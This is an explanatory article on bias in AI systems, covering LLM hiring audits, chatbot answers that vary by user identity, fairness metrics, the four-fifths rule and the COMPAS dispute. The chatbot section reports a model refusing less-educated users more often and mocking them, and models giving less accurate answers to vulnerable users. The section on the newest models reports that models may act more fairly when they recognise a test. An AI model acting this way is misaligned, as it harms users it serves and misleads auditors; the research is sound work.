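An employer can now automate hiring by giving each CV to a *language model*, a program like the one behind ChatGPT that learned to write by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and asking whether to interview the applicant. The model wasn't trained on the employer's past decisions, so it can't have learned to copy them, but it may have learned prejudices from the text it was trained on. Many people also use these models directly, as chatbots, and the answers may depend on who is asking.

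### How bias gets into a general-purpose model

In *pretraining*, the first of two main training stages, a language model learns from text which words tend to follow which. If most nurses in the text are women, the model will learn to predict "she" after "the nurse". Some groups also write little of the text. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite evidence that the filters developers use to remove low-quality or offensive pages remove a disproportionate amount of African American English.

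In *post-training*, developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward it for answers people prefer. This stage turns a text predictor into a useful assistant and introduces ideas about how an assistant should treat people.

Post-training can weaken stereotypes. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI compared four of the company's models before and after the final stage of post-training. When asked "What is 44:4", an unfinished version of GPT-4o-mini told a user named Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants and told a user named Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that the answer was 11. Across 19 kinds of request, the finished models gave stereotyped answers roughly 3 to 12 times less often.

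In hiring decisions, post-training seems to make identity matter more. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models to choose between pairs of applicants for 177 occupations. Each CV stated the applicant's sex, race and disability status. The finished models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others. In the ten models that the researchers could compare with their pretrained versions, post-training had made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large and the disadvantage for disabled applicants about two and a half times as large.

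The pretrained models gave almost no weight to identity or qualifications, so they chose nearly at random. Post-training more than tripled the weight of every qualification, and the same change may explain some of the increase for identity.

Post-training can also shift a model's assumptions without removing its stereotypes. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined stories in which the model had to choose the sex of someone with a given job. Each stage of post-training made the model more likely to choose a woman, and after the last stage the odds were about three times those of the pretrained model. But the model was still more likely to choose a man for the jobs it had associated with men than for other jobs.

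### Fourteen models and two names

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether an applicant's name alone changes a language model's hiring decision. They took 6,006 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The comparison of men and women used 48,048 pairs.

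The table lists the models by the release dates given in the study. "Black +0.61" means that applicants with Black names got a "yes" 0.61 percentage points more often.

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White +2.12 | Men +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women +5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black +0.61 | Women +1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black +3.01 | Women +0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black +0.70 | Women +0.41 |
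| Llama-3.3-70B | No clear gap | Women +0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black +0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | No clear gap | Women +0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black +1.04 | Women +2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Black +0.40 | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black +1.04 | Women +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black +0.67 | Women +0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black +1.60 | Women +0.67 |

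Only the oldest model, from 2023, favoured white names or men. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Every later model either favoured Black names or had no clear racial gap. The three smallest gaps in the table (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on sex) could be due to chance, because so many models were tested.

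Most of the gaps are small. GPT-4o-mini's output was yes for only the Black applicant in 527 pairs and for only the white applicant in 381, a difference of 146 pairs, or 0.61% of 24,024.

A name can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap between races is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave two applicants with the same qualifications different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of them, but it favored each race almost equally often. Some of these differences may be random, because models don't always repeat an answer even on their most predictable setting.

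*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks. Every gender bias it detected favoured women, and every racial bias favoured the minority group. The paper suggests that models trained to avoid harming disadvantaged groups may overcorrect, but it did not compare models before and after post-training, which it would have needed to do to test this. The ten comparisons by Wang and colleagues partly support this explanation, but their pretrained models already slightly favoured women and Black applicants, so post-training enlarged an existing preference instead of reversing one.

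The table includes only one model from 2023, so it is weaker evidence of a reversal over time than it looks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Taken together, they were already 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man.

The test by Gao and colleagues was also simpler than real screening. The profiles were short lists of facts, the models had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do first. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a change in how a model rates an applicant. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, and one model lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the applicant every time. If a name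 had lowered the score by the same amount, a test of shortlisting would have missed it. More realistic prompts can also produce larger gaps between groups. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic context, they found differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

### Why women can get more interviews and lower salary estimates

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that language models estimated higher salaries for men. They took 2,484 anonymous CVs and made twelve versions of each, for men and women from six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%,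 or about $750 to $2,700 a year. The expert role did not reliably shrink the gap.

These versions differed in wording as well as names. A woman might be "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man with the same work history was "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effects of names and wording, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and combined male names with the women's wording and female names with the men's. The table shows how much each change raised the ordinary recruiter's salary estimate.

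| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Wording from men's versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No clear effect | +1.03% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% |

In the senior expert role, the wording had a clear effect in all four models, but the name had one only in Llama. The full gap therefore overstates the effect of a man's name alone. The wording still matters in practice because people describe men and women differently in CVs and references. But a "technical lead" may have a different job from a "people manager", so some of the wording's effect may not be bias.

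The salary results are compatible with the interview results, even for GPT-4o-mini, which appears in both studies. It answered yes for women 1.85 points more often but estimated salaries about 1% higher for the male versions. The difference in cues may be enough to explain this, because the name had no clear effect on its salary estimates once the wording was the same.

For other models, which gender is favoured seems to depend on the question. Gerszberg and colleagues gave the same models the same CVs and asked both whether to hire each person and how much to pay them. The models were generally more likely to hire women, but most offered women lower pay than men. The pay gap averaged under three cents in the dollar but reached 11 cents for one model in consulting. Each question was a separate request, so the lower offers can't be a trade-off for the higher chance of being hired.

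One possible reason is that post-training teaches models not to discriminate in cases resembling "Should we interview her?", while "What would she earn?" looks like a factual question, and men do earn more on average. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the model may be describing the labour market accurately, but an employer who used its estimate to set a salary would reproduce the existing pay gap.

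The age of the models may also matter. The models in the two salary studies were mostly older or smaller than those Gao and colleagues tested, and neither study included a leading model from 2026. Job adverts can change the results too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that preferences for women are widespread, but cites a study in which the wording of adverts in male-dominated fields influenced how ChatGPT judged applicants.

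### Dialect, disability and age

Post-training can hide a prejudice without removing it. Haq and Saldías report that Hofmann and colleagues studied models such as GPT-4. The models described African Americans in positive terms when a prompt mentioned them openly, but judged a writer negatively when the only clue to race was a text written in African American English. Keita and colleagues add that the dialect also led the models to suggest less prestigious jobs. A test that swaps only names might miss this bias, and the dialect of an applicant's cover letter could still count against them.

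Dialect bias also depends on how the question is put. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions that had the same meaning. The models showed more bias when they compared the two versions directly.

The penalty for disability averaged about 6%, but it was less consistent than the advantages for women and Black applicants, since some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured disabled people. In experiments with human employers, disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses. Software could in principle discriminate less, although choosing between two CVs differs from answering a real application.

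Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data of Olmo 3, the only family of models in their study whose data is fully public. Of the conversations about safety in that data, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Conversations arguing for equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This fits the results, but nobody has retrained a model on more such conversations to see whether the penalty disappears.

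There is less evidence about age. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned towards older workers. All ten firmly rejected the statement that younger workers benefit organisations more, but their support for the opposite statement was much weaker. This may reflect caution about insulting older people more than a preference for hiring them. The statements were also about workers in general, and the models may treat a particular applicant differently. *BiasLab* cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified but presented women as younger and less experienced, so age may affect men and women differently.

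### What chatbots tell different users

A chatbot can have access to a user's name because the user mentions it or the product stores it. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats when Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI did their study. They took 1.1 million real requests, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a cover letter, and generated new answers as if the user had a different name.

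Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, compared the answers and found no significant difference in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between those given to men and women or to different racial groups. It also checked the answers for harmful stereotypes. For example, "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, so when asked for ECE projects, the chatbot might suggest teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man.

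Such a pair can also occur by chance. If the chatbot picked each meaning half the time for every user, a quarter of all pairs would match the stereotype and a quarter would be the opposite. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of opposite pairs from the share of stereotyped ones. For gender, the result was below 0.1% for ordinary requests in all six models. It was highest when users asked for a story, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer, except in tasks such as recommending restaurants.

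These numbers are reassuring about names, at least for the models of 2024. However, OpenAI was testing its own products, and the requests were all in English. GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with people's on gender but less well on race, especially for Hispanic users. The method changes only the name, so it can't detect whether people get worse answers because of how they write.

Language models may give much less accurate answers to users with less education or weaker English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users with little education and for users who spoke English as a second language. Accuracy fell most for users in both groups.

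Claude refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. When it refused less educated users, its tone was condescending, patronising or mocking in about 44% of cases, and it sometimes imitated broken English. It also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy, but answered the same questions for others. Software had written most of the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that some were caricatures, so real users may see smaller differences.

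A chatbot's treatment of a user seems to depend as much on how it learns the user's identity as on what that identity is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found significant differences in 1 of 24 comparisons when the background instructions included a name, and in 20 when the user's message openly stated their identity. Haq and Saldías found that two smaller models refused more requests from users who said they were Black. When the request was in African American English instead, the models almost never refused, but their answers on topics such as religion and politics were more negative.

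Models that remember past chats could make these differences more common, because users no longer have to mention their background each time. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about emotions, with and without a stored profile of the user. The profile significantly changed the results of 11 models and made nearly all of those less accurate. The models' emotional advice also varied with the user's age and gender.

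In Eloundou and colleagues' study, gender stereotypes were about twice as common when ChatGPT took the name from its memory as when it came from a profile the user had written, perhaps partly because ChatGPT's instructions described the written profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests. A real memory may also contain someone's job, schooling and health, which could influence answers more than a first name.

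### What is known about the newest models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. They rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four people at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. The models rated Black job applicants about 0.05 points higher, but this could be chance.

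Language models may treat people more equally when a request is recognizable as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four files that were identical except for the names and later asked what the request had been for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among files of different quality. Only 2% of the answers then mentioned such a test, and there was still no clear difference between groups. For hiring, the results ruled out a ranking penalty as large as an earlier study had reported, but they were too imprecise to do so for loans and triage.

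Roy and colleagues also found no overall effect when they gave applicants Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. They tested four recent open models, which anyone can download. Some individual scores still differed widely. DeepSeek gave 30 out of 100 to a surgeon called Rahul Damor, whose surname is from a disadvantaged group, and 70 to one called Rahul Tiwari with the same qualifications. But another model scored Sneha Yadav 23 points above Sneha Jha, whose surname is not in a disadvantaged category. The researchers picked these examples out of thousands of scores, so the examples show that results can be erratic but not that the models tend to score one caste higher.

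Applicant order mattered in both studies. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave a small advantage to whoever came first, about as large as any effect of race or sex in their study. The models in Roy and colleagues' study favoured whoever came last, and when the weaker of two CVs came second, two of the models chose it more often than the stronger one. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, this kind of bias could favour some ethnic groups over others even if the model takes no account of the ethnicity their names suggest.

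Neither study included the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The evidence on chatbots is even older, since the newest models in OpenAI's study of user names were o1-preview and o1-mini, from 2024.

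## How is discrimination measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Most studies of hiring by language models compare how often each group gets a "yes". Researchers can also check how often a system makes mistakes about each group, whether the same score means the same thing for each group, or whether the system treats two similar people alike. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and it usually can't do well on all of them if the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than in another.

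### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure needs only two counts for each group:

*selection rate = people who get the favourable outcome / everyone in the group*

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. If an employer interviews 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 20% / 30% = 0.67. Equal selection rates, which give a ratio of 1, are called *statistical parity*.

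American agencies have used a cut-off of 0.8, the *four-fifths rule*, since 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, generally treats a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact", which the employer then has to justify (EEOC, 2024). The employer above fails the test, but would have passed if it had interviewed four more women.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the employer hires five of the men. The employer passes if it also hires four women, because their hiring rate is then 0.8 times the men's, but fails if it hires three, which lowers the ratio to 0.6. An employer who tossed a coin for each of the 20 applicants would fail about 56% of the time. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the same employer would almost never fail.

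Chance can also hide discrimination. If the employer gives each man a 50% chance of being selected and each woman a 30% chance, the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. But with ten applicants of each sex, women's selection rate will still be at least four-fifths of men's about 32% of the time.

Under the guidelines, a low ratio may not count against an employer if the numbers are small and the gap could easily be due to chance. The agencies may then look at results over a longer period or from other employers. A high ratio may still count against an employer if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. For example, an employer who interviews 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 800 people.

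*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) notes that the rule is simple and intuitive but contains many ambiguities. One problem is that the result depends on whether you count successes or failures. If a landlord's software accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But the software rejects the second group at five times the rate of the first (10% versus 2%).

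The agencies also usually look first at the result of the whole hiring process. If it shows no adverse impact, they don't normally examine each step. A CV ranker that marks women down could therefore go unnoticed if interviewers later favour the women who get through, although this doesn't help the women the ranker excluded.

The EEOC wants to withdraw these guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency was aiming for a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027. Withdrawal would leave the statute unchanged, as did the Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules in July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

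### Counting mistakes

Selection rates don't show whether a system was right about anyone. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims that probably contain a mistake. To test it, inspectors check 1,000 claims from each of two groups, whether or not the model flagged them. They find mistakes in 50% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's, perhaps because more people in group A have irregular earnings that are hard to report. These shares are the groups' *base rates*.

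| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Faulty but not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Correct but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Correct and not flagged | 400 | 760 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Correct claims flagged / all correct claims | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate | Faulty claims missed / all faulty claims | 20% | 20% |
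| Precision | Faulty claims flagged / all flagged claims | 80% | 80% |

Inspectors find a mistake in four out of five flagged files, whichever group the claimant belongs to. But among people who filled in the form correctly, those in group A are four times as likely to be inspected. The favourable outcome is not being flagged, so the selection rates are 50% for group A and 80% for the other group, and the impact ratio is 0.63.

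A "positive" is a prediction that the outcome a model is built to predict will occur, whether that outcome is good or bad. When a bank's model rejects a good borrower, the error is a false positive if the model is built to predict default, but a false negative if it is built to predict repayment. Anyone comparing error rates from two reports should first check which outcome each report counts as positive.

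### What a score means

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. A score has *calibration* if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes this as

*P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)*

for every score *s*, where *Y* = 1 means that the person has the outcome. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the true probability, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. If 0.7 really meant 80% for one group and 60% for the other, an official who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently.

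Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, because precision averages over everyone above the cut-off. Suppose a model flags 400 people in each group. In group A, 300 of them score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6. In group B, 100 score 0.9 and 300 score 0.6. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, precision is 82.5% in group A and 67.5% in group B.

A calibrated score can also be useless. A model that gave every claim the average outcome for its group, say 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish between claims in the same group. A milder form of this problem affects people with little credit history, whose scores stay close to the average. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) finds that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme risk scores, so an organisation that selects the people at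 highest risk may select too few from these groups. It suggests that developers could report a separate, fairer ranking alongside the scores.

### Similar people and imaginary people

All of these measures compare groups. *Individual fairness* instead requires a system to treat similar people similarly. One common way to write it is

*|score of person 1 − score of person 2| ≤ distance between them*

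where the distance describes how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that this measure takes the distance as given, but somebody has to choose it. For example, an employer must decide whether a year in a family shop is close to a year's internship at a bank, and the answer may favour one group over another.

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have got the same score if they had belonged to a different group:

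*score of this person as a woman = score of the same person as a man*

Counterfactual fairness is harder to test than it looks. At St George's, Joe Collier ran a *paired test*, changing only an applicant's race and sex to detect whether the program reacted to those traits directly. But suppose a woman's CV has a two-year gap because she cared for a child. A paired test would compare her with an imaginary man who has the same gap. Counterfactual fairness requires estimating whether she would have had the gap if she had been a man. No record contains the answer, so the estimate depends on a theory of cause and effect that people can reasonably dispute.

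### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It scores people from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. It matched the scores with court and jail records.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend, and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

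| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that precision was roughly equal, so a high score meant much the same for a defendant of either race. Flores and colleagues separately found that the scores were well calibrated. ProPublica answered that this was the viewpoint of the judges who use the scores, and that things "look very different" to the defendants, especially those COMPAS wrongly classed as future criminals.

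Both sides' numbers were correct and came from the same table. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which is what precision measures. The false positive rate is the chance that the program labels someone a risk when they are not going to reoffend, which is what a defendant in that position wants to know.

Chouldechova found that a large gap remained when she counted only scores of 8 or more as high, a stricter cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. She also found that differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

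*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This made precision, the share of people with high scores who reoffended, look better than it was. The error barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did.

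### Why no one could have satisfied both sides

Chouldechova showed with a few lines of algebra that the gap in error rates followed directly from similar precision and different base rates.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. There are *pN* people who will reoffend, and the program flags all of them except the share it misses:

*correctly flagged = pN × (1 − false negative rate)*

Precision is the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged. So for each person it correctly flags, the program wrongly flags (1 − precision) / precision others. If precision is 0.8, for example, that is 0.2 / 0.8, or one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying gives

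*wrongly flagged = pN × (1 − false negative rate) × (1 − precision) / precision*

There are (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

*false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)*

The benefits model had a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups. Only the base rates differed:

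- group A: 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20
- group B: 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

No developer could have made the false positive rates equal without changing at least one of the other two measures. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a human inspector.

COMPAS's precision and false negative rates were not exactly equal for the two races. But even if both races had shared the rates of either one, the different base rates in ProPublica's data would still have produced a gap of 15 to 17 percentage points in false positive rates. The actual gap was 21 points.

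Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in the strict sense within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

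All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is that the average score in a calibrated group must equal its base rate. If people with the outcome average *y* and everyone else averages *x*, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to

*x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)*

Suppose that faulty claims have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. Correct claims must then average 0.3 in group A, where 50% of claims are faulty, and 0.075 in the other group, where 20% are. Honest claimants in group A therefore get much higher scores on average, even though the scores match the actual rate of faulty claims in each group.

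### How serious is the conflict in practice?

The theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure, but an organisation may be able to accept small differences. Suppose the benefits model keeps its precision of 0.8 and false negative rate of 0.2, but the base rates in the two groups are 22% and 20%. The false positive rates are then 5.6% and 5%, a difference few people would consider serious.

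Better predictions also narrow the gap in false positive rates. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, a model with a precision of 0.95 and a false negative rate of 0.05 has false positive rates of 5% for group A and 1.25% for group B. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 4, but honest people in group A are still four times as likely to be flagged as honest people in group B.

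Another way to resolve the conflict is to let precision differ between groups, which Chouldechova thinks may often be the best option. She calculated that if COMPAS had the same precision for both races and the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the white level, the program would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. But even a small difference in precision allows a much wider range of error rates. By her formula, Black defendants could have had the same error rates as white defendants if precision had been about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

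This calculation shows that the numbers are consistent, but not that anyone could build such a model. Building one may have been possible, because ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked defendants by risk about equally well within each race. A higher cut-off for Black defendants would therefore probably have brought the error rates close together. But a court would then be openly using race to decide who counts as high risk, which raises legal problems.

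Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a model can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This is compatible with Chouldechova's result, because an 11-point difference in precision is not very close to equality. The conflict is therefore minor for some systems and serious for others. It was serious for COMPAS because the base rates were 12 points apart and the program could pick the riskier of two defendants only about 64% of the time.

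Equalising a measure can also make people worse off. The benefits office could equalise its false positive rates by flagging another 120 correct claims from group B. Both rates would then be 20%, but 120 more honest people would face an inspection and nobody in group A would gain anything. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) identifies cases in which rules intended to make a system fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026) compares correcting bias to solving a Rubik's cube, where work on one face can disrupt the others.

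### When the label is wrong

Like ordinary accuracy tests, error rates, precision and calibration all rely on recorded outcomes being correct. If the records are biased, these measures can also make a discriminatory model look better than a fair one.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group reoffend. Police watch group A more closely, so they arrest 300 of its reoffenders but only 200 of group B's. One model flags exactly the people who reoffend, and another flags exactly the people whom the police later arrest. A developer who has only the arrest records could calculate the first two rows of this table, but not the last.

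| | Flags all who reoffend | Flags all whom police arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, judged by arrests | A 75%, B 50% | A 100%, B 100% |
| False positive rate, judged by arrests | A 14%, B 25% | A 0%, B 0% |
| Reoffenders it really misses | A 0%, B 0% | A 25%, B 50% |

The first model appears inaccurate and biased against group B, even though its predictions are perfect. The second flags group A 50% more often than group B, although both groups reoffend equally often, and still appears perfect.

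This affects the COMPAS dispute as well, because both sides checked the program's predictions against arrests. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people counted as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police caught reoffenders of one race more often, the error rates and the precision figures could both be misleading.

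Selection rates don't have this weakness, because their formula doesn't use the label. In the hiring example with the A-marker and the B-marker, the model passed the accuracy test but interviewed 45% of all As and 5% of all Bs. An impact ratio of 0.11 would have alerted the employer to a possible problem.

### Choosing a measure

If the people a system flags suffer a burden, such as an investigation or detention, the false positive rate usually matters most. Chouldechova shows how directly it can translate into harm. Suppose a court gave 12 months in prison to everyone with a high score and no prison to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups would be

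*12 months × difference in false positive rates*

With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not. She also tried less extreme rules based on Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges. Under these rules, Black defendants would get longer average sentences at every charge level except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell.

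If the people a system flags get a benefit, such as extra medical care, the false negative rate is usually more important, because it measures the share of people who needed help but didn't get it. Different measures may be appropriate for the same risk score if a court uses it to decide whom to detain and a probation service uses it to decide who gets drug treatment.

A mistaken score can harm people other than the person scored. A reoffender whom the program misses may hurt someone else, and estimates that Chouldechova cites weigh such an error 2.6 to more than 15 times as heavily as a false alarm. This may justify a low cut-off for everyone, but it doesn't justify placing many more of the false alarms on one group.

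Calibration is essential when a person must interpret the score, because otherwise the same number means different things depending on who is being scored. It is not enough if the score also determines who gets detained or refused.

If the label isn't trustworthy, selection rates are the best measure to start with. Equal selection rates are a sensible target for job adverts, or for hiring when past decisions were prejudiced. They make less sense for predicting crime, because a court that had to flag the same share of every group might detain low-risk people from one group while releasing high-risk people from another.

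An organisation should choose its main measure before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick one that its system passes. It should also publish the results on the other measures, along with the base rates, so that outsiders can see what it gave up by choosing that measure.

For the benefits office, the choice depends mainly on what happens after the model flags a claim. If the inspector only writes to ask for a missing payslip, the claimant can clear up a false alarm in a few minutes, and equal precision may be a reasonable goal. If the office stops payments while it investigates, an honest family may be unable to pay the rent, and the gap between 20% and 5% is the first thing to fix.

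## How are real systems tested for discrimination?

The benefits office could calculate its error rates because it had a record of each claimant's group and inspectors had checked every claim in the sample. Few organisations start with both kinds of information, and outsiders who suspect discrimination often have neither.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its CV-screening software disadvantages women. It first has to define the outcome. "Hired" would be a poor choice, because the software only decides which CVs a recruiter reads, so the employer should look at which CVs the software passed on. Next it needs each applicant's sex, perhaps from an equal opportunities form. It can then compare men and women at each stage:

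| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software passes on the CV | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Recruiter offers an interview | 100 of 400 | 90 of 300 | 1.20 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

The whole process passes the four-fifths rule, but the software on its own fails it.

The employer then checks whether the gap could be due to chance. If the software really passed men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 100,000 tests. With the same percentages but only 50 men and 50 women, a gap this large would turn up about a third of the time, so the employer would need more applications before concluding anything.

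The employer can find the inputs behind the gap by scoring the same CVs again with one input removed. If ignoring career breaks raises the women's pass rate to 38% and leaves the men's at 40%, career breaks explain most of the gap. An investigator who can't run the model can use regression, a statistical method that compares men and women who are alike in other recorded ways. A regression that included career breaks would show little difference between the sexes, but to clear the software, the employer would still have to show that career breaks matter for the job.

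New York's financial regulator used regression to investigate customers' complaints that the Apple Card's credit decisions discriminated against women. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that the bank could explain each decision by factors such as income, debt and missed payments. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

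The employer should repeat the test after release, because the applicants will change, the developer may update the model, and a recruiter may move the cut-off. Repeating it before release is also useful, since a single run can mislead. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) describes an audit that compared five ways of building a model from US census survey data and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels while the models were being built changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed and sample changed it in 54%, so the changes that seemed to come from missing labels may be ordinary noise.

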